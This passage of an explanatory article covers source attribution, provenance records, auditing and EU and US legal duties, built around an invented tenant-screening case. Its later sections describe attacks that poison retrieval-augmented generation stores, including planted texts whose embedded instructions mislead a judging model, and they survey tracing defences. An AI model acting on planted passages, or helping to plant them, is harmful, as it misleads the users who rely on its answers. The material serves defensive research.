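In the Ruiz case, the main danger is that the model may have ignored the match and attributed the debt to her because of the surname. To test for this, the auditor should edit the match to name another person, remove the broker's listing, and see whether the model still attributes the debt to her. Changing a number would not reveal the problem. If the auditor changed £900 to £740 in every passage, the model would probably report £740, since it is unlikely to have read about her debts in training, and the test would count the claim as coming from the passages even if the model had relied on the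 surname.

### Citations with more detail

Some researchers try to make citations more informative by measuring each document's influence or by training the model to explain the citation. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, do the former for answers that cite up to two of ten retrieved documents. They remove each document, have the model write a new answer, and give the document one of four labels:

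| | Removing it changes the answer | Removing it changes little |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | used | hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | uncited but influential | low influence |

In Faizan and Alharthi's main example, the question is whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two right documents, so an ordinary check would find nothing wrong. But after removing each document, they labelled only one of the cited documents "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". Seven uncited documents counted as influential.

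The gap may be real, but this measurement exaggerates it. The influence score is based 80 per cent on changes in the answer's wording and 20 per cent on changes in its citations. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, so about half the documents qualify however little they affect the answer. The average score in the example was 0.97 out of 1, which means that removing almost any document changed nearly all the words and citations. A model that rephrases its answer whenever the prompt changes would score just as high.

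Faizan and Alharthi also ran the system on 7,405 questions. Its citations matched the benchmark's supporting documents with an average score of 71.55 per cent, and 53.53 per cent of its answers were correct. Citing the right document is evidently easier than answering correctly, at least for the 3-billion-parameter model they used. The full run did not measure influence, because they switched off the removal test, which would have required 11 answers per question instead of one.

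Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, instead train a model to state how it used each source. After every sentence of its answer, the model names the source sentences and gives each a label:

- Quotation: the answer copies the source or stays very close to its wording.
- Compression: the answer shortens or summarises the source.
- Inference: the answer draws a conclusion that the source supports.

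The model first learns to imitate 12,540 example answers, with labels that GPT-4o proposed and people checked. It then trains on 5,256 more examples and receives a reward when its text and labels resemble those of a reference answer.

To count as correct, a label must name the right document, sentence and type of use. On the test questions, GenProve's labels had an F1 score of 51.2 out of 100. The best of 14 other models scored 44.6, and the model that Wei and colleagues started from scored 32.5. The first training stage alone raised that model's score to 50.5, so the reward-based training added only 0.7 points. All the models scored highest on quotations and much lower on inferences.

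These labels could help a reader decide what to check. Software can verify a quotation by searching for it, while a clerk who saw a sentence labelled "inference from *a* and *b*" would know to check the match. But the labels are not evidence that a source influenced the answer. The reward depends on agreement with the reference labels, and the people who checked those labels could judge only whether a source supports a sentence. A model that answered from memory and then found a suitable source would get the same reward as one that had used the source to write its answer.

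### Whether support is enough

Support seems to be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true. A doctor may remember a dose and look up the reference afterwards, and the patient is no worse off if the reference confirms it. Anyone who has the passage can check support, even years later and without access to the model. Influence depends on a particular model, prompt and set of passages, any of which the operator may have replaced by the time somebody asks. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a legal document that must comply with local law. A source confirming that the document complies is useful even if the model never saw that source.

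Wallat and colleagues reply that many readers can't judge the sources. Documents in law and medicine are complex, so people may take a citation as a sign that the model relied on the source, and trust the answer too much. This is a good reason not to present citations as a record of how the model reached its answer. But if the cited document doesn't support the claim, better checks of support would protect those readers more directly than measuring influence would.

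Abbas and colleagues go further and write that a passage does nothing to confirm a claim if it merely agrees with the claim and did not produce it. That is too strong, because if a model recalls a date and a passage independently gives the same one, the reader has two sources instead of one. However, the model may have picked a passage that agrees and ignored another that doesn't. A reader can guard against this by looking at all the retrieved passages, and doesn't need to know what influenced the model.

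Someone who wants to change the answer needs to know what influenced it, not only what supports it. Suppose the assistant cites the broker but relied on the court's entry and the surname. Ana Ruiz could spend months getting the broker to delete its listing, and the assistant would still give the same answer. Worledge and colleagues similarly argue that finding a source that contradicts a model's false statement does little to help developers correct the model, because it doesn't explain why the model made the statement.

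Different purposes therefore call for different evidence:

| Purpose | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to believe an answer | support |
| Checking a draft against the law | support |
| Finding a passage that the model misread | influence |
| Choosing which record to correct so that the answer changes | influence |
| Tracing an answer to a planted passage | influence |
| Checking that the stated reason was the real one | both |

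Publishers could be paid for text that supports an answer or for text that influenced it, depending on which the payments are meant to reward.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use ContextCite to find the sentences that most influenced an answer, then ask the model whether those sentences support it. On 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks, Llama-3-8B was better at recognising its own wrong answers this way than when it reread the whole text. If the assistant had relied on the surname, the court's entry would be at the top of the list of influential sentences. A clerk who read the entry would see that it names A. Ruiz of Leeds but doesn't establish that she is the applicant.

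## Auditing an answer, contesting it and correcting the stored facts

A year after losing the flat, Ana Ruiz complains, and an auditor has to find out why the assistant answered yes. By then the company may have rewritten its query and replaced its matching software, and the broker will have updated its list many times. The auditor can reconstruct the answer only from what the company saved at the time.

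### What an auditor needs to rerun an answer

| Item | In the Ruiz case | How the company can keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | the landlord's words and the time of asking | log |
| Query or prompt | the SQL query, or the full text given to a language model | log |
| Version of the store | the court, match and broker tables as they stood that day | versioned tables |
| Derivation | *ab* + *c* | provenance polynomial |
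| History of each fact | which software made the match, and where the broker got its listing | records of origin, for example in W3C's PROV format |

The polynomial supplies only the derivation. It contains identifiers, so an auditor with only the polynomial can tell that *a* contributed to the answer but not what *a* contained. The question and the query have to be kept together, because a question badly translated into a query produces a wrong answer with a correct derivation.

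To correct an entry in a versioned table, the software keeps the old row, gives it an end date, and adds a new row with a start date. The auditor can then query the table as it stood on any day. Silvello lists keeping query results fixed while a database changes as one of the unsolved problems in data citation, and points to recommendations from the Research Data Alliance, an international body that promotes data sharing. These include keeping dated versions of the data, storing each query with the time it ran, and saving a checksum of the result (a short code computed from it). If a rerun gives the same checksum, the auditor has recovered the original result. The recommendations are for researchers who cite data in papers, but a screening company has the same problem.

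If a language model wrote the answer, the company also needs to log the passages in the order the model received them, the exact model version and its settings. The log should include the answer itself, because a rerun won't be possible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

A company under investigation has a motive to rewrite its log. One protection is a hash chain, in which every entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51, and repairing entry 51 breaks the link to entry 52. The company could still recompute the whole chain, so it has to deposit the latest hash regularly with somebody it doesn't control, such as a regulator. The auditor can then verify that nobody has altered the earlier entries since the deposit, but not that they were true when the company wrote them. The hashes also need to cover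 the contents of the rows, because ProvSQL's random identifiers stay the same when the contents change.

A record may be complete inside the company but incomplete by the time the affected person receives it. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by checking the same finding separately against the whole knowledge graph, the facts the system has linked to the finding, and the explanation it delivers. When the researchers replayed 21 findings about company shares, the linked facts and the delivered explanation were sufficient for 19. The other two lacked the trading volumes they depended on. After the researchers fixed this, all 21 passed.

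An auditor could apply the same test to whatever the screening company discloses. If the company sends Ana Ruiz only the court's record, running the query on *a* alone returns nothing, so the disclosure can't be the whole explanation. The auditor needs the query for this, but not access to the rest of the store.

Nasir and colleagues also applied their method to hospital waiting times in England. Their figures for 532 providers agreed with the official workbook. The system recorded one further provider, which had no data, as unavailable instead of entering a zero. A screening company should likewise record a court register as unavailable when it can't reach it, because otherwise the log will look as if the search had found no judgments. Nasir and colleagues have not yet tested whether their records help human auditors.

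### From seeing the facts to changing the decision

The argument that attribution protects people like Ana Ruiz runs as follows:

1. The record contains the facts that the system actually used.
2. The affected person may see them.
3. She can show that one of them is false.
4. Correcting that fact changes the outcome.
5. Attribution therefore enables her to overturn a wrong decision.

A query engine's provenance contains the facts it used, as long as the engine has kept every derivation. A language model's citations may omit the facts it used, since the model can cite one passage and rely on another.

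An accurate record doesn't help someone who can't see it or who is given different information instead. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on a dispute from Vienna in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The agency then sent her a score and other information indicating that her credit standing was very good. It explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

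An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received a sufficient explanation. The agency supplied nothing more, and the city council responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain how it reached the result in CK's case. The judgment leaves open whether the assessment was wrong, and neither the court nor anyone else had publicly identified a stored fact behind the refusal.

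In an American case, the parties did trace a false answer to a stored record. The US Supreme Court recounts in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) that a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report marked him as a possible match for a name on a Treasury Department list. The list covers people, such as terrorists and drug traffickers, with whom American businesses may not deal. The credit agency TransUnion had compared only first and last names. When Ramirez requested his file, TransUnion sent him a copy without the alert, then a separate letter about it. It eventually removed the alert.

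This was ordinary name-matching software, not a language model, but it made the same error as in fact *b*. The Treasury's entry was about somebody, as *a* is, but the software attached it to the wrong person. Ramirez found out only because the dealer told him about the alert.

Ana Ruiz may find it harder to prove that *b* is false than to learn that the company used it. If the court register gives the debtor's date of birth, her passport is enough to disprove *b*. If it gives only "A. Ruiz of Leeds", she has to prove that she isn't that person, while knowing almost nothing about them. The outcome may then depend on who has the burden of proof. Under US law, a credit agency must delete a disputed item that it can't verify, even if the consumer hasn't disproved it.

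The correction may also come too late, since the landlord will probably have let the flat to someone else, and it may not change the answer at all because of the broker's listing. The argument therefore depends on a complete record, a right of access, a realistic standard of proof and a correction that covers every derivation. Data provenance can supply the record and identify the corrections, but the law has to provide the rest.

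### Secrets, other people's data and faulty rules

Companies often object that an explanation would expose their trade secrets. The derivation *ab* + *c* contains no program code or weights, so it reveals much less than a scoring formula would, though it might still show which brokers the company buys from. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a company that claims secrecy must hand the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The court also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An authority could confirm the answer by rerunning the query on the stored facts, without publishing either.

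Other people's privacy is a stronger objection in this case. If *b* is false, then *a* is about another woman's debt. A court register may be public, but an electricity account isn't, and the company may have used one to link the debtor to the applicant. The Court of Justice applies the same procedure to this objection and wants companies to choose, where possible, a form of disclosure that does not infringe other people's rights. The company could tell Ana Ruiz that it relied on an electricity account in Leeds and name only the street. If she has never lived there, she can contest the link.

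Sometimes the stored facts are all true but the rule applied to them is wrong. Suppose the landlord's policy is to ignore debts more than six years old, but the query used to refuse Daniel Moss adds up all his debts. He has no false record to correct. The derivation would show him that the total included an old debt, but he would have to know the policy to recognise the mistake. He needs a right to contest the decision as well as a right to correct his data.

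A complete explanation of a long derivation may be unreadable. The Court of Justice considers neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step concise and intelligible enough. It suggests that, for profiling like CK's, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Software can compute that from a polynomial. Ana Ruiz would read: "Withdrawing both the match and the broker's listing would have changed this finding, but withdrawing the match alone would not."

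However, a company could report an unhelpful change. For example, it could truthfully say that the finding would disappear without the court's record and the broker's listing, but the court's record is correct and she can't get it deleted. With ten thousand facts, there may be a great many unhelpful combinations like this. The company should therefore let people choose the facts they dispute, then calculate the effect of removing those facts.

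### Withdrawing the false match

Suppose Ana Ruiz proves that she isn't the debtor, and the company withdraws *b*. The assistant still answers yes because of the broker's listing, *c*. Whether the finding should survive depends on how the broker made its listing:

| What the history of *c* shows | Polynomial | After *b* is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The broker had an independent source | *ab* + *c* | *c* (yes) |
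| The broker copied the court's record and the company's match | *ab* + *ab* = 2*ab* | 0 (no) |
| The broker took the court's record and made its own match, *b*′ | *ab* + *ab*′ | *ab*′ (yes) |

If the broker copied, *c* is the product of *a* and *b*, and substituting *ab* for *c* in the polynomial gives 2*ab*. The coefficient 2 means there are two derivations, but both use the same two facts. The only minimal witness is {*a*, *b*}, so deleting *b* removes the answer.

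If the broker made its own match, *b*′ may repeat the mistake in *b*, but it is a separate fact that the broker controls. The evidence against *b* counts equally against *b*′, yet the finding stands unless the broker accepts that evidence and withdraws its match.

An auditor can replace *c* with *ab* on paper without changing the store. The broker's row remains, so the next landlord's query will find it and return yes. To prevent this, the company can mark *c* as a derived fact, which the database deletes whenever *a* or *b* is removed. The company could also delete the row by hand, but the broker's next delivery would probably restore it. The match could also return the next time the matching software runs. A lasting correction therefore needs a new stored fact, "A. Ruiz of Leeds is not Ana Ruiz", which the software must check before it makes a match.

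All of this depends on knowing where *c* came from. If the company has no history for the listing, its record will contain *ab* + *c* even if the broker copied every word, and the deletion test will wrongly indicate that independent evidence remains. A PROV record from the broker is only the broker's account, so the auditor should ask for the original source and compare it with the listing.

### Finding the other answers that used the match

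Deletion propagation means working out how deleting stored facts changes the answers derived from them. The company's software looks up every saved polynomial that contains *b*, sets *b* to 0 and recalculates. For Ana Ruiz it might find these four answers, with *g* standing for a separate debt of £150 and *p* for her application:

| Saved answer | Polynomial or expression | Without *b* | What the company should do |
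|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sent to the first landlord | *ab* + *c* | *c* | investigate the broker's listing |
| Finding sent to a landlord who doesn't use the broker | *ab* | 0 | retract it and tell the landlord |
| Total of her debts | *ab* ⊗ 900 + *g* ⊗ 150 | £150 | replace £1,050 with £150 |
| List of applicants without a judgment | *p* ⊖ *ab* | *p* | add her to the list |

A company that checked only for answers that disappear would miss the last two, because the total changes and the list of clean applicants gains a name.

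An index from each fact to the answers that used it makes the search fast, but the search covers only answers whose full provenance the company has saved. If a language model summarised her file for a landlord, the summary has no provenance polynomial. If an engine kept only the most likely derivation of an answer, the record may omit *b* even though another derivation uses it. The company also can't search a landlord's own notes.

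The search is also too narrow if the matching software made the same kind of mistake about other people. Suppose it linked "A. Ruiz" to Ana Ruiz because it compares only surnames and initials. Thousands of other matches could be wrong for the same reason, but a search for *b* would miss them because their polynomials don't contain it. If the company has recorded which version of the software made each match, it can look up the version that made *b*, find every match from that version, check a sample and set the unreliable ones to 0.

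The Ramirez case shows that a list of the answers that used a false fact can determine who is entitled to damages. TransUnion had wrongly placed alerts on the files of 8,185 people in the class that sued, but it had sent only 1,853 of those people's reports to potential creditors during the period in question. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could sue in federal court over the inaccurate alerts, because a misleading alert that stays in a file has not caused concrete harm.

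### The smallest set of deletions

One can also start with an unwanted answer and work out which facts to delete to remove it. Removing the answer requires deleting at least one fact from each of its minimal witnesses. For *ab* + *c*, the minimal witnesses are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}, so the smallest sets of facts to delete are {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*}.

In general, this is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard: no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. For a fixed query, the difficulty depends on how the tables join. Take again the query that links a court record to Ana Ruiz through an electricity account, with the provenance

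*a*₁*m*₁*u*₁ + *a*₁*m*₂*u*₂ + *a*₂*m*₃*u*₂

Each fact is like a pipe in a network that carries water from the court records through the matches to the accounts. The smallest set of deletions corresponds to the fewest pipes that must be closed to stop the flow, and standard algorithms find it quickly even in a large network. Here the smallest set has two facts, for example *a*₁ and *a*₂, because no single fact occurs in all three terms. Exact Shapley values and probabilities are intractable to compute for the same query, so a question about provenance can be easy to answer even when ranking the facts is hard.

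Other queries have no such shortcut. Cibele Freire and colleagues proved in 2015 that finding the smallest set is NP-hard for a triangle query, such as one that looks for a name, an address and a telephone number with a stored link between each pair. An auditor can still use software that solves many practical cases, or accept a small set that may not be the smallest.

A second aim is to lose as few other answers as possible. Suppose the real debtor is Adela Ruiz, and the company has correctly matched her to the court's record with a fact *r*, so that the finding against her is *ar*. Deleting {*a*, *c*} would wrongly clear Adela as well as Ana Ruiz, while deleting {*b*, *c*} would clear only Ana. Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan showed in 2002 that when a query combines joins with projections, it can be NP-hard even to decide whether a deletion without such side effects exists.

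These results are less of an obstacle to Ana Ruiz than they seem, because she has neither aim. She wants the false facts removed, however many there are, and the true ones kept. A small set of deletions can include true facts, as {*a*, *c*} does, and a company that deleted facts merely to change an answer would be falsifying its store. The calculation is more useful for deciding which facts to investigate.

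### What the law requires

The pounds and the Leeds address suggest Britain, which has its own version of EU data protection law. Suppose instead that the flat is in Dublin, where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act apply. These are the main duties, together with the American law on credit reports:

| Provision | Applies in December 2026 | Facts | Logic or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
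| GDPR Article 15 | yes | the person's data, and which of it an automated decision used | the procedure and principles, in plain language |
| GDPR Article 16 | yes | correction of inaccurate data | none |
| GDPR Article 22 | yes | no separate duty | human review and a chance to contest the decision |
| AI Act Article 12 | no, from December 2027 or August 2028 | logs, mostly without specified contents | none for the affected person |
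| AI Act Article 86 | yes, but its reach is disputable | no express duty to list them | the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | yes | everything in the file, and its sources | none for a rental refusal |

Article 15 is the most useful to Ana Ruiz because it entitles her to a copy of her personal data and, where the company didn't get the data from her, to any available information about its source. That should cover both the match and the broker's listing. The company might reply that the match is its own inference, but the Court of Justice has held that the GDPR's rules on informing people cover personal data a company generates itself.

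For automated decisions, Article 15 also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice reads this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used. This is close to a derivation in plain language. A list of facts without the rule would not be enough, nor would a general description of how screening works. But the court did not require the company to give her everything she would need to verify the explanation herself. An expert in the Vienna case had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to each of her data items, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

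This right covers at least decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The assistant's answer is a finding rather than a score, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a landlord who refuses everyone for whom the answer is yes, even if he argues that he made the decision and the assistant only informed him.

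Article 22 then lets her demand human review, give her own view and contest the decision, at least where the decision rests on a contract or her consent. Article 16 lets her have the false match corrected, and Article 19 requires the company to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the match, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The correction should therefore reach the broker if the broker got its information from the company. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described in summer 2026 as still under negotiation.

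The AI Act adds rules for the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III. The list includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness but does not mention the screening of private tenants, so the assistant would be high-risk only if looking for unpaid judgments counts as evaluating creditworthiness. In that case, Article 12 will require the assistant to be able to log events automatically. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices.

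Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to the aai-institute's guide for engineers, *Record keeping*. The text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* has one exception for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, which must log the reference database they searched and the input that led to a match. For a face match, the law will thus require roughly the record that an auditor needs for *b*. A company that matches people by name could satisfy Article 12 with much less.

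Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from whoever used the AI system to make the decision, here the landlord. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's current version of the text, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't expressly require a list of the facts used. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the explanation should include the specific data and how the system used it. This is sensible, because people can't correct an error they can't see, but BEUC is calling for guidelines to that effect rather than describing settled law.

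Regulation 2026/1744 did not postpone Article 86. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. But under a clause in Regulation 2026/1744, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the postponed rules take effect. A landlord could argue that this exempts every system now in use. The clause's wording gives this argument some support, but Article 86 would then apply to almost nothing until December 2027, which counts against the argument.

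Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In a commentary published before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned how much this right would add to the GDPR but still expected it to be useful. The right could matter most where a human makes the final decision and gives the AI system's output only limited weight, because the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply there.

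The US Fair Credit Reporting Act takes a different approach. It treats companies that sell tenant-screening reports as credit reporting agencies, and it concentrates on the facts in their files. A landlord who refuses an applicant because of a report must tell her so and name the agency, but doesn't have to explain how he weighed the report. She can then get everything in her file, including the sources, and the dispute proceeds as follows:

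1. She tells the agency which item is inaccurate or incomplete.
2. Within five business days, the agency passes the dispute to whoever supplied the item, who must investigate it too.
3. The agency investigates free of charge, normally within 30 days, or up to 45 if she sends further information during that time.
4. It corrects or deletes the item if it is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify.
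5. It sends her the result within five business days of finishing.

The agency may restore a deleted item only if the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must then notify Ana Ruiz. If she asks, the agency must also report the deletion to landlords she names who received the item in the previous six months. These duties resemble the technical steps of keeping a false fact from returning and finding the answers that used it. But they apply to each item separately, so she has to dispute both the broker's listing and the match. If the agency's file contains only the finding "unpaid judgment", without its sources, she won't know there are two items to dispute.

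## Finding planted or corrupted facts after a wrong answer

The errors in Ana Ruiz's file were accidents, but somebody can also plant a false or misleading item, called a poisoned fact, in a store to change a system's answers. It takes very few of them. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) planted five texts for each question they targeted, in stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Without any defence, the RAG system gave the planted answer to between 69 and 100 per cent of those questions, depending on the attack and the dataset. Before the attacks, it had answered 80 to 94 per cent of them correctly.

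Five texts are enough because the model reads only the few passages that the search returns, and in these tests the search returned five. A planted text has to rank among those five for the chosen question and then lead the model to the false answer. Some attackers instead want the system to refuse to answer. In either case the text rarely affects other questions, so an operator who checks a random sample of answers will probably never see its effect.

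### Prevention, detection and tracing

Prevention controls what enters the store. Detection examines retrieved passages and tries to remove or outweigh the bad ones before they affect the answer. Tracing starts after someone reports a wrong answer and looks for the texts that caused it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published defences in a similar way, by the pipeline stage at which they act.

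Detection works badly against a determined attacker. RobustRAG has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so a single planted passage has little effect. The method fails once more than half of the retrieved passages are planted, and when a system retrieves five passages, five planted texts can take every place. A common filter flags passages with statistically unusual wording. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google, it missed every planted text in all nine main attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried.

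Tracing comes too late to help whoever received the wrong answer. But it starts from a known question and a known false answer, so nobody has to examine millions of texts for every possible falsehood.

### Comparing the derivations of several wrong answers

If a query engine produced the answer, the answer's provenance limits which stored facts could be responsible, because a fact that occurs in no derivation of the answer can't have produced it. Several wrong answers can narrow the list further if their derivations have a fact in common.

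In a new invented example, with its own lettered facts, a court register gives each judgment a status code, and a separate table explains the codes. Somebody has altered the table so that fact *c* lists code S as "unpaid". The code really means "satisfied", the court's word for paid. Facts *a*, *d* and *e* are the register's entries for three people.

| Question | Answer | Derivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
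| Does Ben Cole have an unpaid judgment? | yes | *ac* | wrong |
| Does Carla Dunn have an unpaid judgment? | yes | *dc* | wrong |
| Does Femi Ojo have an unpaid judgment? | yes | *ec* | wrong |
| Has Ben Cole ever had a judgment? | yes | *a* | right |

If the query expresses the question correctly, true facts can't produce a false answer. Each of the three wrong answers must therefore rest on at least one false fact, and an answer with several derivations must have a false fact in every one. So either *c* is false, or *a*, *d* and *e* are all false. One false fact is a simpler explanation than three, so an auditor should check *c* first by looking up code S in the court's own documentation.

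The simpler explanation could still be wrong. If one program had read all three entries from scanned pages and mistaken another letter for an S each time, *c* would be true and the three entries false. The derivations would be the same in either case, but the history of the entries might show which one happened. A fact used in nearly every answer will also turn up in most wrong answers, whether or not it is false, so the auditor should look at the right answers too. If *c* had contributed to hundreds of findings that people later confirmed, it would be much less likely to be false.

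Fact *a* could still be false even though the last answer about Ben Cole used it and was right. The entry might belong to another Ben Cole, while this one had a judgment in a court that the register doesn't cover. The entry could also give the wrong amount, which wouldn't affect an answer about whether he ever had a judgment.

An attacker might instead try to hide a true finding, for example by planting a record that two names belong to different people. The finding is then missing from the system's answers, so the auditor has no answer to trace back to the planted record. To find the record, the auditor needs provenance that covers missing answers, through subtraction or negative tokens.

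### Tracing planted passages in RAG

RAG produces no derivation to inspect, but a log of the prompt narrows the possible sources of the wrong answer to the passages the model read. The operator also has to check the passages that ranked just below those, because some of them may be planted too and would move up once the operator deleted the ones above.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, deal with this by searching repeatedly. Their system, RAGForensics, works as follows:

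1. A user reports a question and the wrong answer.
2. The usual search returns the texts closest to the question.
3. A language model reads each text, together with the question and the wrong answer, and decides whether the text is poisoned. Its instructions tell it to disregard its background knowledge.
4. The software sets the poisoned texts aside and searches again, which brings up the next candidates.
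5. It stops when it has found as many harmless texts as the RAG system normally retrieves.

This method requires full access to the stored texts, but not to the internals of the search or the language model. Its weakness is that the judging model has to read the attacker's text, which may contain instructions as well as false statements.

An overlapping team later built RAGOrigin, which relies on measurements instead of a model's opinion:

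1. The software sorts the store by similarity to the question and divides it into batches of five.
2. The RAG model answers the question from one batch at a time, and another model checks whether the wrong answer comes back.
3. The search ends when half of the batches tested no longer reproduce the error. If only the first batch reproduces it, the search ends after two batches, or ten texts. If the first three do and the next three don't, it ends after six.
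4. Each text in these batches gets three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text, and how probable that model finds the wrong answer after reading the text.
5. The software puts the scores on a common scale and averages them.
6. A clustering method splits the texts into two groups by average score, and the higher group counts as poisoned.

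The split adapts to the scores, so nobody has to choose a threshold. But because the method always divides the texts into two groups, it has to search beyond the top five. If all five are planted, it will wrongly label some of them as clean. When Zhang and colleagues examined only the top five texts, the method missed up to 80 per cent of the planted ones.

### How well the tracing works

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets and against fifteen attacks. These are the ranges for the nine main attacks on Natural Questions, five of which aim at a false answer and four at a refusal:

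| Method | Aim of the attack | Texts classified correctly | Harmless texts flagged | Planted texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGOrigin | false answer | 98–100% | 0–3% | 0% |
| RAGOrigin | refusal | 100% | 0–1% | 0% |
| RAGForensics | false answer | 97–98% | 4–5% | 0–1% |
| RAGForensics | refusal | 29–45% | 0–2% | 61–80% |
| Unusual wording | false answer | 51–64% | 0% | 100% |
| Unusual wording | refusal | 50–54% | 0% | 100% |

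RAGForensics nearly matched RAGOrigin on false answers but failed on refusals. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to instructions in the planted texts that misled the judging model. The refusal attacks still succeeded on 68 to 93 per cent of the questions after the operator deleted everything RAGForensics flagged, but on none after deletions based on RAGOrigin.

The percentages describe only the texts that the narrowed search examined, usually a few dozen at most. A 3 per cent false-alarm rate therefore applies to a few texts close to the question, not to millions of texts. The wording filter flagged nothing and still classified 50 to 64 per cent of the examined texts correctly, so the other 36 to 50 per cent must have been planted.

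ContextCite and AttriBoT, a fast form of leave-one-out, did much worse at the same task, classifying 53 to 76 per cent of texts correctly. Zhang and colleagues blame the two methods' reliance on a single measure of contribution. Leave-one-out also does badly whenever several texts give the same answer.

RAGOrigin also worked well on a store of 16.7 million texts. A trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in language-model fees. Attackers who knew exactly how the method worked hardly reduced its accuracy, which stayed at 97 per cent or more on Natural Questions. But RAGOrigin's developers designed those attacks themselves, and an outsider with more to gain might find a better one.

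In another test, the false answer appeared only when the model read two planted texts together, like *a* and *b* in the Ruiz case. RAGOrigin scores each text alone, so its third score could easily miss such a pair. RAGOrigin still classified 96 to 100 per cent of texts correctly, probably because each planted text closely resembled the question and so did well on the other two scores. A pair that resembled the question less would be a harder test.

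### What a trace assumes

RAGOrigin relies on users to report errors honestly. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong, and the software would trace the true texts that produced it. If the operator deleted them, the attacker would have damaged the store without planting anything. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person check the flagged texts before anyone removes them.

It also assumes that a planted text caused the error. The clustering always produces a higher and a lower group, even if none of the texts were planted. To catch errors that come from the model itself, Zhang and colleagues ask it the question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, they attribute the error to the model. They tested this check on 100 errors per dataset that had occurred without an attack, and it recognised 97 per cent of them. The test included no poisoned cases, so it doesn't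 show how often the check would dismiss a real attack because the model gives the same wrong answer without the passages.

None of the three scores measures whether a text is true. Suppose a RAG version of the screening assistant wrongly reports a judgment against Ana Ruiz, and she complains. The court's entry for "A. Ruiz of Leeds" resembles the landlord's question, and a model that matches people by surname is more likely to give the wrong answer after reading it. RAGOrigin could well put that entry in the higher-scoring group, although it is a correct record of somebody else's debt. The operator would have good reason to look at the entry but not to delete it.

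### Finding the planted words inside a passage

If an attacker plants one sentence in an otherwise accurate document, deleting the whole passage removes useful text along with the false claim. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a system that tries to find the exact words that were planted.

The software needs a log of the full prompt that shows where each passage began and ended. After an error, it first hides the wrong answer where it appears in the highest-ranked passage and runs the model again. If the error persists, it hides whole passages one at a time, then sentences within the passage that mattered most, then phrases. Finally, it keeps halving the phrase that mattered most, down to a minimum of four characters, as long as hiding the remaining piece still stops the error.

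In Cui and Liu's example, a model reads three passages and answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. One passage names Canberra as the capital, another describes Sydney as the largest city but not the capital, and the third, a planted note, gives Sydney as the capital. Two passages contain the word "Sydney", but only hiding the planted note stops the error.

Cui and Liu compared the marked characters with the planted ones. They also adapted the two earlier systems to mark words instead of whole passages. These are the F1 scores across five attacks, averaged over four open models:

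| Method | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| RAGCharacter | 0.85–0.98 | 0.77–0.95 |
| RAGOrigin, adapted | 0.38–0.82 | 0.38–0.70 |
| RAGForensics, adapted | 0.36–0.72 | 0.28–0.66 |

At most 18 per cent of the text RAGCharacter marked was innocent, compared with 18 to 81 per cent for the adapted systems. The comparison favours RAGCharacter somewhat, because RAGCharacter locates the words it marks by searching for the wrong answer. Cui and Liu acknowledge that this suits attacks that state the false answer outright. A falsehood spread over several sentences or passages would be harder to find.

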